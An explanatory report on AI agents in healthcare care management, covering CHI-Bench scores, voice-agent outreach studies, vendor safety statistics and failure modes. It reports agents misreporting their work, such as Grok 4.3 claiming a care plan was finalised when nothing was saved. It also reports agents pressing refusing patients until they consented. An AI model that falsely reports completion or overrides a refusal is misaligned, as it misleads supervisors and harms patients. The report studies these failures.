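Publicity for the benchmark, including WBOC's *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*, led with the best result across all 75 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 28 percent success rate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best in care management, where it succeeded in 32.0 percent of single attempts but succeeded all three times on only 8.0 percent of tasks.

| Model and type of work | Single attempt | At least one of three | All three |
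|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, care management | 32.0% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, care management | 24.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, care management | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, utilization management | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5, utilization management | 32.0% | 48.0% | 12.0% |

In care management, Opus 4.7 attempted each of 25 cases three times and passed 24 of the 75 runs. It passed two cases on all three attempts, four cases twice and ten cases once, and it failed the other nine every time. This is close to what would happen if it had a 32 percent chance of success on every attempt, regardless of the patient. It would then pass about 3 percent of cases all three times and 69 percent at least once, compared with the 8 percent and 64 percent observed.

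Opus 4.6 was far more consistent in utilization management, where its three scores are nearly the same. It succeeded with much the same cases every time. An insurer could identify those kinds of request, give them to the agent and keep the rest for its nurses. This would not work with Opus 4.7 in care management, because one success is a poor guide to whether the next attempt will succeed, even with the same patient.

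A clinic would normally run the agent once for each patient, so the single-attempt score is a better estimate of how many cases it would complete correctly. The all-three score, which Chen and colleagues consider the one that matters in practice, shows whether the clinic can rely on the agent for a given kind of case. Both scores are too low here for unsupervised work.

Opus 4.7 succeeded in at least one of three attempts in 64 percent of cases, but a clinic would have trouble matching that rate by running the agent three times and keeping the best result. Someone would have to work out which attempt was good. The attempts also include a phone call, and a patient is unlikely to sit through the same interview three times.

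Part of the gap between 92 percent for bookings and 32 percent for whole cases may be due to the number of steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98.3 percent of the time and can't repair mistakes. It would complete a five-step booking correctly about 92 percent of the time, but a 68-step case, the average length for Opus 4.7 in CHI-Bench, about 31 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and agents do repair some mistakes. But it suggests that an agent can look very good at each piece of Mrs. Doyle's case and still usually get something wrong.

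### A queue of 25 cases

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an agent could handle many patients at once, as a care manager does. They put all 25 care management cases into one session and told the agent to finish them in any order. Opus 4.7's success rate fell from 32.0 percent to 2.7 percent, or two successes in 75 attempts over three sessions. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 1.3 percent to zero.

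The agents started many cases but finished few. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues inspected, the agents had a median of 21 cases open at once and kept conversations with different patients together in working memory. In care management and utilization management, they reached a final decision or care plan in only three to eight of the 25 cases. Opus 4.7 made about 304 tool calls per care management session, or roughly 12 per patient, whereas a person needs 21 steps for an average task in the benchmark. It used only about half of the text it could hold, so it didn't run out of memory.

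Ordinary software can probably fix this by starting a separate session for each patient, giving the agent only that patient's records and closing the session when the case is done. This should bring the success rate back to the single-case figure, and it also removes a way for one patient's medicines to end up in another's care plan. But something other than the agent must then decide whose case comes first, which is a large part of a care manager's job on a busy morning.

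### Where the runs went wrong

All 30 agents together passed 147 of 2,250 care management runs, or 6.5 percent. Chen and colleagues sorted the 2,103 failures as follows.

| Main cause | Failed runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clinical or protocol judgment | 1,052 | 50.0% |
| Required step left out | 433 | 20.6% |
| Ran out of time, looped or gave up | 309 | 14.7% |
| Wrong or malformed tool call | 147 | 7.0% |
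| Misread a written rule | 113 | 5.4% |
| Invented a fact, result or consent | 38 | 1.8% |
| Fault in the test software | 11 | 0.5% |

These categories are rough. A language model summarised most of the failures, and a program then assigned many of them to categories, partly by searching the summaries for certain words. The largest category includes both runs in which the agent wore down a patient who had refused and runs in which it treated her properly and she still didn't join.

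The table suggests that omissions are a bigger problem than inventions, at least when agents do paperwork. Agents left out a required step more than ten times as often as they made something up. Chen and colleagues defined invention strictly, and a second check moved 88 of 136 suspected inventions across the three domains into other categories. Even if all 136 had been real, they would have accounted for only about 2 percent of all failures.

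Agents' fabrications can still be alarming. In one run, Grok 4.3 handled the case of a 79-year-old woman with a substance use disorder who had lost her housing. The medical record system kept rejecting the agent's entries because the dates were in the wrong format. The agent stopped trying to save them and confidently reported in its summary that the assessment was complete, the care plan was final and the case was closed. None of this was in the record. A supervisor who read only the summary would have thought the patient had a care plan.

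Another run failed after Kimi K2.6 called a tool by the wrong name at its fourth step. The error message listed the correct names, but the agent ignored them and spent the rest of the run trying to write its own program to reach the tools. It never got to the assessment of the patient, who had severe depression and was taking less of her medicine than prescribed because of the cost.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty in care management is conducting the conversation rather than knowing the policies. They tested this by removing parts of the handbook. Without the chapters on procedure, GPT-5.5's success rate in utilization management fell from 32.0 to 17.3 percent, while its rate in care management stayed close to zero. However, the care management rate could hardly have fallen further, because it started at 1.3 percent. They ran this test only on GPT-5.5.

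Other results in the benchmark support the conclusion better. GPT-5.5 had the same handbook for both kinds of work but did far better at the kind that mostly involves applying written rules. Across all 30 agents, the success rate also fell as patients became more reluctant, from 11.5 percent with those willing to talk to 8.9 percent with hesitant ones and 4.4 percent with those who began by refusing.

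The agents failed almost nine times out of ten even with a cooperative patient, which is a reason for caution. Policy knowledge seems to matter too. In successful care management runs, the agents had opened 82 percent of the handbook documents relevant to the case, compared with 63 percent in failed runs. Conversation seems to be a major obstacle, but an agent that handled it perfectly would still fail many of these cases.

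### Results with newer models

Agents have improved since those tests. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) began each task with a written procedure of about 5,200 characters, with instructions on how to work through a case and which kinds of decision the agent must not make alone. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 14 of the 25 care management cases (56 percent), a result they submitted to the benchmark's leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 also completed 14, in a run they didn't submit.

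With only 25 cases, the uncertainty is large, and Johnson and Naimi put the plausible range for the Opus 4.8 result at 37 to 73 percent. Each model also tried each case only once, so there is no score for how often a model completes the same case on all of three attempts. If successes were as scattered across attempts as those of Opus 4.7, an agent that completes 56 percent of cases on one attempt would complete only about 18 percent on all three.

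It isn't clear how much the procedure helped. Opus 4.8 scores 40 percent on the public leaderboard without it, so the difference is four cases. Johnson and Naimi couldn't use their own comparison run because a missing password had stopped the simulated patients from working. When they tried the procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's successes fell from six to two out of 24. They conclude that in care management such a procedure makes little difference or does harm.

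The newer models probably explain more of the gain. GPT-5.5 passed one of 75 care management runs in the original tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of 24 without any added procedure. The two teams' set-ups differed, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large. Anyone using CHI-Bench to decide what agents can do should therefore check the date of the score. Still, Opus 5 did no better than Opus 4.8.

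Johnson and Naimi also gave Opus 4.8 a specification for each case, which described what the finished work should contain. They drew it from the case's policy and published standards, without looking at the answer key. Compared with the general procedure, the specification raised the single-attempt score from 40 to 68 percent in prior authorization and from 16 to 39 percent in utilization management. In care management, the score fell from 56 to 40 percent.

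This fits the idea that care management is hard for reasons other than not knowing what the paperwork requires. However, the two care management runs used different models to play the patients, and the same simulated patient might agree to join in one run and refuse in the next. A revised specification reached 52 percent, but Johnson and Naimi discounted the gain, partly because one patient had happened to say yes.

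Smaller models often tried to save something to the record and moved on without checking whether it had worked. Johnson and Naimi tried a simple fix that may be useful to clinics that run such models. They added one sentence telling a model from Alibaba to reread every entry after saving it. In prior authorization and utilization management, its successes rose from two to four out of 20. That is too few to prove anything, but rereading entries is a good habit, and it targets the kind of failure that left Grok's patient without a care plan. Having ordinary software do the check would be safer still.

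### How far to trust the scores

The biggest problem with the care management score is how the benchmark treats refusal. Fifteen of the 25 patients refuse at first, and the agent passes those cases only if the patient eventually agrees freely to join. Yet in discussing one failed run, Chen and colleagues cite a handbook rule that a clear refusal is final after limited clarification, and that the agent should then close the case and tell the patient how to come back. An agent that followed this rule with all 15 patients would fail those cases and could score at most 40 percent. Some recorded failures may therefore be cases that a good supervisor would have approved.

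Simulated patients don't mishear questions, step away from the phone or forget which tablet is which, so real calls may be harder. They can also be more rigid than real people, because some scripts have them refuse consent for the rest of the call after a single clumsy phrase. The model playing the patients has also changed over time, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.7 played the patients, while Johnson and Naimi say the benchmark specified a Claude Sonnet model that its maker has since retired, so they had to substitute a newer one.

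According to Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.7 generated the cases, played the patients and judged the results in the original tests, and it was also the agent with the best care management score. As a precaution, agents also had to pass checks by ordinary code, which a lenient judge couldn't override. A healthcare worker also reviewed nine runs by Opus 4.6 and agreed with the judge on 66 of 69 individual decisions. When GLM-5.2, a different company's model, judged three of the agents again, GPT-5.5 kept its overall score of 20.9 percent, but Opus 4.6 dropped from 28.0 to 21.8 percent. GLM-5.2 did not rejudge Opus 4.7, whose score of 32 percent could therefore be somewhat too high.

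All-or-nothing scoring, however, can understate how useful an agent's work is. In Johnson and Naimi's run with the care management specification, the agent passed only 10 of 25 cases but earned about 90 percent of the available points. If a pass means full marks, the 15 failed cases must have averaged about 83 percent. A nurse who received these as drafts might have had little left to do.

That makes agents look more useful as assistants than the pass rate suggests, but points don't measure how dangerous a mistake is. The missing 17 percent in Mrs. Doyle's plan might be a leaflet about salt, or it might be the fact that she sleeps in her armchair. The nurse would have to find out what is missing, and a mostly correct plan gives her little indication of where to look.

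There is also very little human data to compare the agents with. One healthcare worker attempted five of the care management cases and completed four, although three of the patients refused at first. This shows that the tasks are possible and suggests that people did better than the agents in the original tests. But with only five cases, the worker's true success rate could be from about 38 to 96 percent, which includes the newer models' rate of 56 percent. Chen and colleagues have left a full human baseline for future work.

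## What has automated outreach to patients achieved?

Voice agents have helped health systems phone many more patients than their staff could, and some of those patients have accepted a screening test or attended a first appointment. But the studies that vendors cite mostly measure how many patients were reached and how many agreed to the care offered, so they can't show whether anyone became healthier. The impressive safety figures that vendors publish come partly from calls in which nurses and doctors pretended to be patients.

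### How a call works

Unlike the simulated patients in CHI-Bench, who typed their answers, Mrs. Doyle will speak by phone. An agent that calls her has to recognize her speech correctly, reply quickly enough to hold a conversation and leave an accurate record. Hippocratic AI's system, Polaris, is a useful example because the company has described it in two long papers.

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic design. Speech recognition turns the patient's words into text. A primary language model works through a checklist of what the call must cover and generates each reply, using input from specialist models on subjects such as medicines and laboratory results. A speech generator then reads the reply aloud. The fourth version, which Mukherjee and colleagues described in 2026, had more than thirty specialist models.

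Short answers are hard to hear over the phone. If the agent asks Mrs. Doyle how many pounds she has gained since Friday, her answer of "five" can sound like "fine". When Polaris receives a one-word answer, it lists similar-sounding words, and a second model picks the one that best fits the conversation. Mukherjee and colleagues report that this cut errors on single words from 2.4 to 0.2 percent and takes a tenth of a second. If her answer still doesn't make sense, the agent asks a specific question, such as whether she meant a medicine's name or its dose.

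The agent also has to start speaking within about a second, or the pause feels unnatural. Recognising speech and generating the voice take up to half of that, leaving the language model roughly half a second to begin its reply. Waiting longer would sometimes be safer, because agents still have trouble telling when a patient has finished speaking (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025, *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*). If a breathless patient stops for air halfway through a sentence, the agent might move on to the next question.

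Some of the checking models work during the conversation. If Mrs. Doyle mentions a painkiller that people with heart failure shouldn't take, for example, one of them can alert the primary model. Others need more time, so the agent pauses for them before a sensitive step. In the company's audits, the primary model made errors in 7.4 percent of decisions about whether to involve a human, compared with 0.07 percent for the whole system. On medicines, the error rate was 3.1 percent for the primary model and 0.01 percent for the whole system.

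The checking models did not improve the recognition of medical words. The error rate was 7.3 percent with or without them. These models mostly work from a transcript, so they are unlikely to catch a wrong number in it if the number is plausible.

Ordinary software checks the agent's tool calls, such as sending a text message or transferring a patient to a nurse, before and after they run. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* lists other functions that would be useful in care management, such as calling back at a time the patient chooses and waiting while she takes her blood pressure.

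The agent starts filling in its form during the call. Afterwards, another program checks the whole transcript for answers the patient gave early or changed later, then either sets a final value for each field or marks it as unresolved. Names, dates and medicines go into the record only if the patient has confirmed them. In late 2025, reviewers rechecked every field in a random 2.5 percent of live calls. They corrected fewer than two fields in 1,000, and about one call in 200 had at least one mistake. In 60 percent of the calls with mistakes, the cause was misheard speech or a problem elsewhere in the software.

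These are good results for a form, but an accurate form can still leave out something important. If Mrs. Doyle says she is sleeping well and doesn't mention the armchair, the agent will record her answer correctly, but the record won't include the armchair.

### Patients reached and tasks completed

Reports on outreach often combine four outcomes: calls made, patients reached, tasks completed and health improved. For example, an agent might call a patient, who answers, books a visit and stays out of hospital. Agents are clearly good at making calls, and can phone thousands of people in a week with little staff time. But success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next.

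In September 2024, WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, used Hippocratic AI's agent to call patients who were due for colorectal cancer screening and had no active online account. The agent offered to send them a home stool test. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared the 517 Spanish speakers with the 1,361 English speakers. Among the Spanish speakers, the agent reached 69.6 percent, and 18.2 percent agreed to receive a test. Among the English speakers, the figures were 53.0 percent and 7.1 percent.

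The Spanish speakers were easier to reach, but that explains only part of the gap in acceptance. Among patients who answered, about 26 percent of Spanish speakers accepted the test, compared with 13 percent of English speakers. This is encouraging because Hispanic patients in the United States have lower screening rates than white patients, and a badly designed agent could have widened that disparity.

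The agent called both groups, so the study shows which group responded better but not how much the calls achieved. A letter or a call from a Spanish-speaking nurse might have worked as well. Bhimani and colleagues suggest that these patients may simply have been receptive to personal outreach. They also had no data on how many patients completed the test, which they call a critical limitation. Most of the authors work for Hippocratic AI, and the corresponding author is its chief medical officer.

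The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025) reported that a hospital-based clinic mailed a test to every patient aged 45 to 49 who didn't opt out. If a patient hadn't returned the test within ten days, a health navigator called, and Spanish speakers got a bilingual navigator. The programme measured completed tests, which is a much better outcome than agreement to receive one. An agent could perhaps make the reminder calls in a programme like this, and the clinic could tell from the completed tests whether the calls worked.

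Over seven weeks in late 2025, RadiantGraph (2026), a vendor, tested its voice agent with nearly 8,800 members of Oshi Health, an online clinic for digestive conditions. People answered about 24 percent of the calls. Members who received a call were 3.42 times as likely to complete a first appointment as those who didn't. The company reports a 24.7-fold increase among members who had an account but no appointment.

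These ratios are hard to interpret because the company's press release doesn't include appointment rates. A rise from 1 to 3.4 percent and a rise from 20 to 68 percent would produce the same ratio. In the release, the company calls the study controlled but doesn't mention random assignment or say whether "received" means that the agent called the member or that the member picked up.

If RadiantGraph compared everyone it tried to call with similar members it didn't call, the effect is very large. Assuming that unanswered calls changed nothing, the 24 percent who answered must have completed appointments at about 11 times the rate of members who weren't called. For members with an account but no appointment, the rate would have to be about 100 times as high, which is possible only if no more than one in 100 uncalled members completed an appointment. If RadiantGraph instead compared people who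 answered with everyone else, much of the difference could arise because people who want an appointment are more likely to take a call from the clinic.

The savings in staff time are easier to believe. RadiantGraph estimates that the agent saved 75 hours per 1,000 contacts, or four and a half minutes each, which is about how long a short phone call takes.

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise several other programmes that used Hippocratic AI's agent. One followed 5,590 older adults with kidney disease whose blood pressure was monitored at home. A single welcome call from the agent raised the share of completed calls from 46.2 to 62.4 percent, and the longest calls more than doubled, to about seven minutes. Mukherjee and colleagues write that this led directly to more reliable monitoring and better adherence to treatment, but they give no blood pressure readings or adherence rates.

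WellSpan also used the agent to call 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results. It reached 5,019 of them and had a full conversation with 2,734. Completed conversations are a fair measure of success here because the task was to tell the patient her result, but three-quarters of the patients would still have needed a letter or another call. In a pilot for patients preparing for a colonoscopy, 30.8 percent had a full conversation, even though all 1,627 had opted in. Those who rated the calls gave them an average of 8.65 out of 10, but patients who hung up early or never answered are probably underrepresented in that score.

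| Programme | Patients involved | Reached | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal screening calls | 1,878 | 69.6% of Spanish speakers, 53.0% of English speakers | 18.2% and 7.1% agreed to receive a test |
| Oshi Health appointments | Nearly 8,800 | 24% of calls answered | First appointment 3.42 times as likely |
| Blood pressure monitoring | 5,590 | Completed calls up from 46.2% to 62.4% | No figures for readings taken |
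| Mammogram results | 11,000 | 45.6% | 24.9% had a full conversation |
| Colonoscopy preparation | 1,627 | 30.8% had a full conversation | No figures for preparation |

None of these results is a health outcome, and neither are those from a study of chronic care calls in which the agent remembered what patients had said in earlier calls. Each reference to an earlier call was associated with about two and a half more minutes of conversation, but satisfaction stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of engagement, but longer calls may also give the agent more chances to mention earlier ones.

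Agents may also find problems that patients don't report. Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* describes a study of Medicare wellness visits in which nearly one in three older adults who reported no falls in the past year showed at least two signs of fall risk. Finding such signs in Mrs. Doyle would help her only if someone then checked how she walks and had a rail put in her bathroom.

Adams and colleagues want to know whether agents reduce complications, emergency visits and readmissions. They recommend randomised trials for high-risk uses, such as advice on treatment, and lighter studies for administrative work. For calls after discharge, a hospital could randomly assign patients to a call from an agent, a call from a nurse or usual care, then count readmissions within 30 days among everyone assigned, including people who never answered.

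Such a trial would have to be large. If 20 percent of patients normally returned to hospital and the calls cut this to 18 percent, the trial would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of patients for most researchers, but WellSpan's agent had nearly two million conversations in 13 months, so the companies with the most to prove are well placed to run the trial.

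### Where the safety figures come from

Hippocratic AI's main safety evidence is a test described in a preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. The preprint covers more than 307,000 calls and involved 6,234 American nurses and physicians. The company's Polaris 3.0 announcement gives the exact number as 307,038 and describes them as "test calls". Its research list describes them as "real patient calls", which appears to be a mistake because Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the clinicians talked to the agent themselves. Clinicians flagged anything worrying they heard, the company's nurses reviewed the flags, and physicians settled the difficult cases.

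The agent gave correct advice in about 80 percent of test calls before the first version of Polaris and in 99.38 percent with Polaris 3.0, the last version tested. Advice that could have caused severe harm rose from 0.06 percent of calls to 0.10 percent, and fell to 0.00 percent only with Polaris 3.0.

The company's accounts don't always agree. The preprint reports that Polaris 1.0 was correct 96.79 percent of the time, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues report 93.23 percent and about five times as much potentially severe harm. The company may have reclassified some errors or added calls. The trend is clear either way, but the differences between the accounts are larger than the gains the company now advertises between versions.

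In April, Hippocratic AI (2026) claimed 99.90 percent correct clinical advice and 0.00 percent severe harm, and reported more than 180 million patient interactions. The company's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* now gives the same accuracy figure for a newer version and claims "zero" incidents of harm in over 323 million interactions. The company says clinicians made about 775,000 test calls, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of interactions that readers could easily assume they had checked.

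Mukherjee and colleagues also report that human clinicians gave correct advice only 81.16 percent of the time. They call the two sets of tasks equivalent but don't explain what the humans did, so the comparison is hard to assess. Most of the human errors were harmless, and none could have caused severe harm.

### What zero events can prove

Even a perfect record leaves some room for harm. Suppose that an agent gives dangerous advice in a share *p* of its calls, and that reviewers check *n* independent calls. The chance that they find no dangerous advice at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which

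(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier limit of 1 percent for 300 clean cases.

If all 307,000 test calls had been free of severe errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would be 3/307,000, or about one call in 100,000. At that rate, 250 million interactions would include about 2,400 cases of severely harmful advice. That is the highest number consistent with such a result, and the true number could be zero.

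The limit should be higher, because earlier versions did make severe errors. Mukherjee and colleagues give a margin of error for the final version's accuracy that implies its results come from about 65,000 calls. On the other hand, an "interaction" seems to be much smaller than a call, since they count more than 115 million interactions but only "more than 10 million" calls. At that ratio, 250 million interactions would be about 22 million calls.

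| Test calls without a severe error | Upper limit on the rate | Events in 250 million interactions | Events in 22 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 307,000 | 1 in 102,000 | 2,400 | 210 |
| 65,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 11,500 | 1,000 |

A rate of 0.00 percent could be anything below 0.005 percent, rounded down, which would allow three severe errors in 65,000 calls, or almost 9,000 in 180 million interactions. The company probably means that it found none, but it would be better to publish how many severe errors it found and how many calls clinicians reviewed.

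The rule of three also assumes that the calls are independent, but these weren't entirely, because each clinician made about 49 of them on average. A nurse who never thinks to mention sleeping in an armchair will leave it out of every call, so her 49 calls provide less information than 49 calls by different people.

Reviewers can also miss errors. If they catch only a share *d* of the severe ones, the upper limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*), or about one in 11,000 for 65,000 calls and a catch rate of one half. The catch rate matters a great deal because physicians saw an error only if the clinician on the phone had noticed it.

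### Why live calls are different

Even a larger test with clinicians couldn't set an upper limit on the rate of harm in live calls, because the rule of three applies only to the kind of calls that reviewers sampled. Nurses who pretend to be patients know which symptoms matter and what they are called. A real patient like Mrs. Doyle may not know that her armchair has anything to do with her heart, and she may have the television on during the call. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly argue that live calls reveal failures that rarely appear in curated data.

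Testers might also be harder on the agent than patients are. They could invent an emergency in every third call, while most real calls are about appointments. The test could therefore overstate or understate the risk of live calls, and its results alone don't show which.

Harm is also harder to observe in live calls than in testing, where the tester knows the right answer and can flag a wrong one immediately. If the agent tells a patient that her weight gain can wait, she may hang up satisfied. If she is admitted to the hospital two days later, nobody will connect the admission with the call unless someone compares the two records. An agent that has harmed patients could therefore still have "zero incidents" on record because no one reported the harm.

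RadiantGraph's claim of no safety incidents in its study comes from live calls, but far fewer of them. If it called all 8,800 members once and 24 percent answered, it had about 2,100 conversations, so the true incident rate could still be as high as one in 700. The company also reports no escalations. Hippocratic AI's agent escalated 0.77 percent of connected calls in August 2025, and at that rate RadiantGraph would have had about 16. Its calls may have been simpler, or its agent may have missed some patients who needed help.

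Clinicians have to review a random sample of live calls to estimate the risk in them. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method for a German chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. Software screened all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days. Experts reviewed the flagged conversations and checked a sample of those rated adequate to see what the screening had missed.

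Hippocratic AI could do this on a much larger scale. It already has people recheck the forms from a random 2.5 percent of live calls. If independent clinicians judged the medical advice in the same share of 10 million calls, they would review 250,000. If they found no severe errors, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors in calls with actual patients would be about one in 83,000. The company could then check hospital records for the week after each reviewed call to find patients who came to harm after a conversation that had seemed fine.

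## How does automated outreach fail?

Automated outreach can fail at any point between dialling the number and acting on the record of the call, and many failures go unnoticed. For example, a patient may expect a nurse to ring back, but the record shows a completed call, so nobody looks further. Researchers have measured some errors, such as misheard speech, fairly well. They have studied others only in simulations or reported them in a few cases. There don't seem to be any published rates for some errors, such as agents giving health information to the wrong person.

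Suppose the agent calls Mrs. Doyle at ten on Monday morning.

### The wrong person answers

Suppose an agent calls Mrs. Doyle, a patient with heart failure, and her sister-in-law, also a Mrs. Doyle, answers and says yes when it asks for her by name. If the agent then says it is calling about her heart failure, it discloses the patient's diagnosis, which can't be undone. It may also save the sister-in-law's answers, such as that she sleeps well and has no swelling, in the patient's chart. The clinic would probably find out only if the family complained or a nurse noticed that the answers didn't fit the patient.

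The usual protection is to say nothing about health until the person has given details that match the chart, such as a full name and date of birth. Software can enforce this. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice agents on simulated calls to an electricity company. The software blocked all access to account records until the caller had given an account number, a full name and one more detail. It locked after three failed attempts and never revealed which detail was wrong, which would have helped someone guessing. The agents followed this rule in 99.0 percent of the calls that received a verdict. But an agent that never identified the caller also passed, so the figure doesn't show that agents are good at identifying people.

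Outreach is harder because the agent places the call. Mrs. Doyle can't easily tell the clinic's agent from a fraudster who wants her date of birth, and Adams and colleagues expect that spam calls and robocalls have made patients sceptical. A careful patient might well hang up. The hospital could print the agent's number on her discharge papers and let her call back.

Even when the right patient answers, someone else may be listening. One simulated patient that Chen and colleagues wrote for CHI-Bench, a retired teacher with post-traumatic stress disorder, agrees to join only if the caller first checks that she is somewhere private. Every agent should ask patients whether they are somewhere private, which takes five seconds.

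### The agent mishears

A transcript could have 95 percent of its words right and still name the wrong drug. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) gives the example of software that transcribes "insulin glargine" as "insulin lispro." Suppose Mrs. Doyle takes glargine, which works slowly over about a day. Lispro acts within minutes, so if the mistake reached her medicine list and someone acted on it, her blood sugar could fall dangerously low.

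Behling found that a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper had an error rate on accented English of 23.0 percent for all words and 30.8 percent for medical terms. On the doctors' side of mock primary care consultations, the rates were 19.1 and 23.4 percent. Large commercial systems should do much better, but the gap is still a good reason to ask a vendor for its error rate on drug names. *Beyond WER* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversational English from India, Indonesia and Latin America, where headline error rates poorly predicted how useful the transcripts were.

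Illness can also make a patient's speech harder for software to understand. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands aloud to Amazon's Alexa. Two Whisper models made about 14 more errors per 100 words for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition. The gap was smaller with the larger model, and people with mild cognitive impairment did no worse than those with normal cognition. The researchers excluded one command containing a phone number because the software made many errors on it for every group. Such errors would be a problem for an agent that needs to take down a callback number.

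Stroke and Parkinson's disease can cause slurred speech, or dysarthria. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems. The leading ones got 1 to 2 percent of words wrong for mildly affected speakers, but every system got more than half wrong for severely affected speakers. The study had only eight speakers, all with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and they wore head-mounted microphones, which pick up speech better than a phone held at arm's length.

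Background noise can also make calls fail, especially when it includes speech. In the calls that Meyer and colleagues simulated, street noise did no harm, but a television cut the share of calls that agents completed correctly from 38.7 to 8.6 percent. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and responded to it. Mrs. Doyle may well have her television on at ten in the morning. The agent could ask her to turn it down, but it would first have to detect the sound.

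*τ-Voice* (2026) added noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking to simulated service calls, and the best voice agent's success rate fell from 51 to 38 percent. A strong text model's success rate was 85 percent, so most of the loss came from switching from text to speech. These results suggest that agents would do worse by phone with the patients in CHI-Bench, who typed their answers.

| Condition | Result | Main limit of the evidence |
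|---|---|---|
| Medical terms, accented English (Behling) | 30.8% errors, against 23.0% for all words | Small models |
| Dementia (Cohn and colleagues) | About 14 more errors per 100 words | Patients read short commands |
| Mild slurring (Alsayegh and Masood) | 1–2% errors for the leading systems | Two speakers |
| Severe slurring (Alsayegh and Masood) | More than 51% errors for every system | Four speakers |
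| Television in the room (Meyer and colleagues) | 8.6% of calls completed, against 38.7% in quiet | Simulated utility calls |
| Noise and varied accents (*τ-Voice*) | 38% of tasks completed, against 51% | Simulated service calls |

The evidence on older adults in general is less settled. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) tested how well speech recognisers handled older Dutch people talking to a chatbot designed for geriatric care. Some inputs still caused high error rates.

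None of these studies measures what happens when the patient mishears the agent. If the agent asks "Any swelling?" and a patient hears "Are you well?", she may answer "Oh yes", and the agent will flag a symptom she doesn't have. If the question were worded differently, the same mistake would hide a real symptom. The transcript wouldn't show the error in either case. Reading her answers back catches some errors, but a patient who can't hear well may agree out of politeness. It is safer to ask her to say in her own words what she has understood, or to send the questions by text. For medicines, she can read out the label, and someone can compare it with the pharmacy's record.

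Care management patients are more likely than most people to have had a stroke or to have dementia or Parkinson's disease. A vendor's average for all callers may therefore greatly overstate how well the agent works for these patients, so a clinic should test it on recordings of patients like its own.

### The patient says no and the agent keeps asking

After confirming Mrs. Doyle's identity, the agent asks her to join the care management programme. She replies, "I'm managing, thank you."

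Agents in CHI-Bench often treated a patient's refusal as something to overcome. Chen and colleagues counted 337 failures in which an agent kept reframing the programme until a patient who had refused said yes, which they call "illegitimate consent". These failures made up 15 percent of the 2,250 care management runs. The label is meant for patients who begin by refusing, and only 1,350 runs involved such patients, so the rate in those runs was about one in four. Agents persuaded these patients in an acceptable way in only about 60 runs.

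In one run, GPT-5.4 called Arun Desai, a simulated patient with kidney failure and diabetes. He said he was doing fine with his routine and every programme added paperwork. The agent asked whether he would like to decline, but then offered a customised version with a different schedule and continued until he agreed. It recorded him as engaged, with consent. The benchmark's handbook required the agent to accept his refusal after a brief clarification, although his first answer was closer to a polite brush-off than a flat no, and some human callers would also have tried again.

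The record of that call was accurate, because Desai did eventually say yes. A supervisor who checked only for a yes in the transcript would have approved it.

The count of 337 is approximate because it comes from the same rough sorting as the benchmark's other failure categories. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents pressure real patients.

#### Why agents do this

The agents weren't learning from their scores during the test, so the rule that only enrolment counted as success can't by itself explain their behaviour. Their instructions are a more likely cause. Several tasks required the agent to complete the intake, outreach and assessment and finalise a care plan, but the software wouldn't accept an assessment without consent, so a refusal blocked the rest of the task.

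A clinic that rewards enrolment would make the problem worse. Let *q* be the chance that Mrs. Doyle agrees each time the agent asks, *V* the value of her enrolment to the clinic, and *c* the cost of asking once more. Asking again pays whenever

*q* × *V* > *c*

If another attempt has a 10 percent chance of success (*q*) and an enrolment is worth $50 (*V*), the attempt is worth $5 on average. An agent that is already on the phone can make it for a fraction of a cent. A nurse has to spend time and faces the discomfort of pressing a sick woman who has said no, so she will usually stop sooner. Repeated attempts also make enrolment more likely. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. Training an agent on enrolments, or keeping whichever script enrolled the most people, would therefore probably produce a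 persistent agent.

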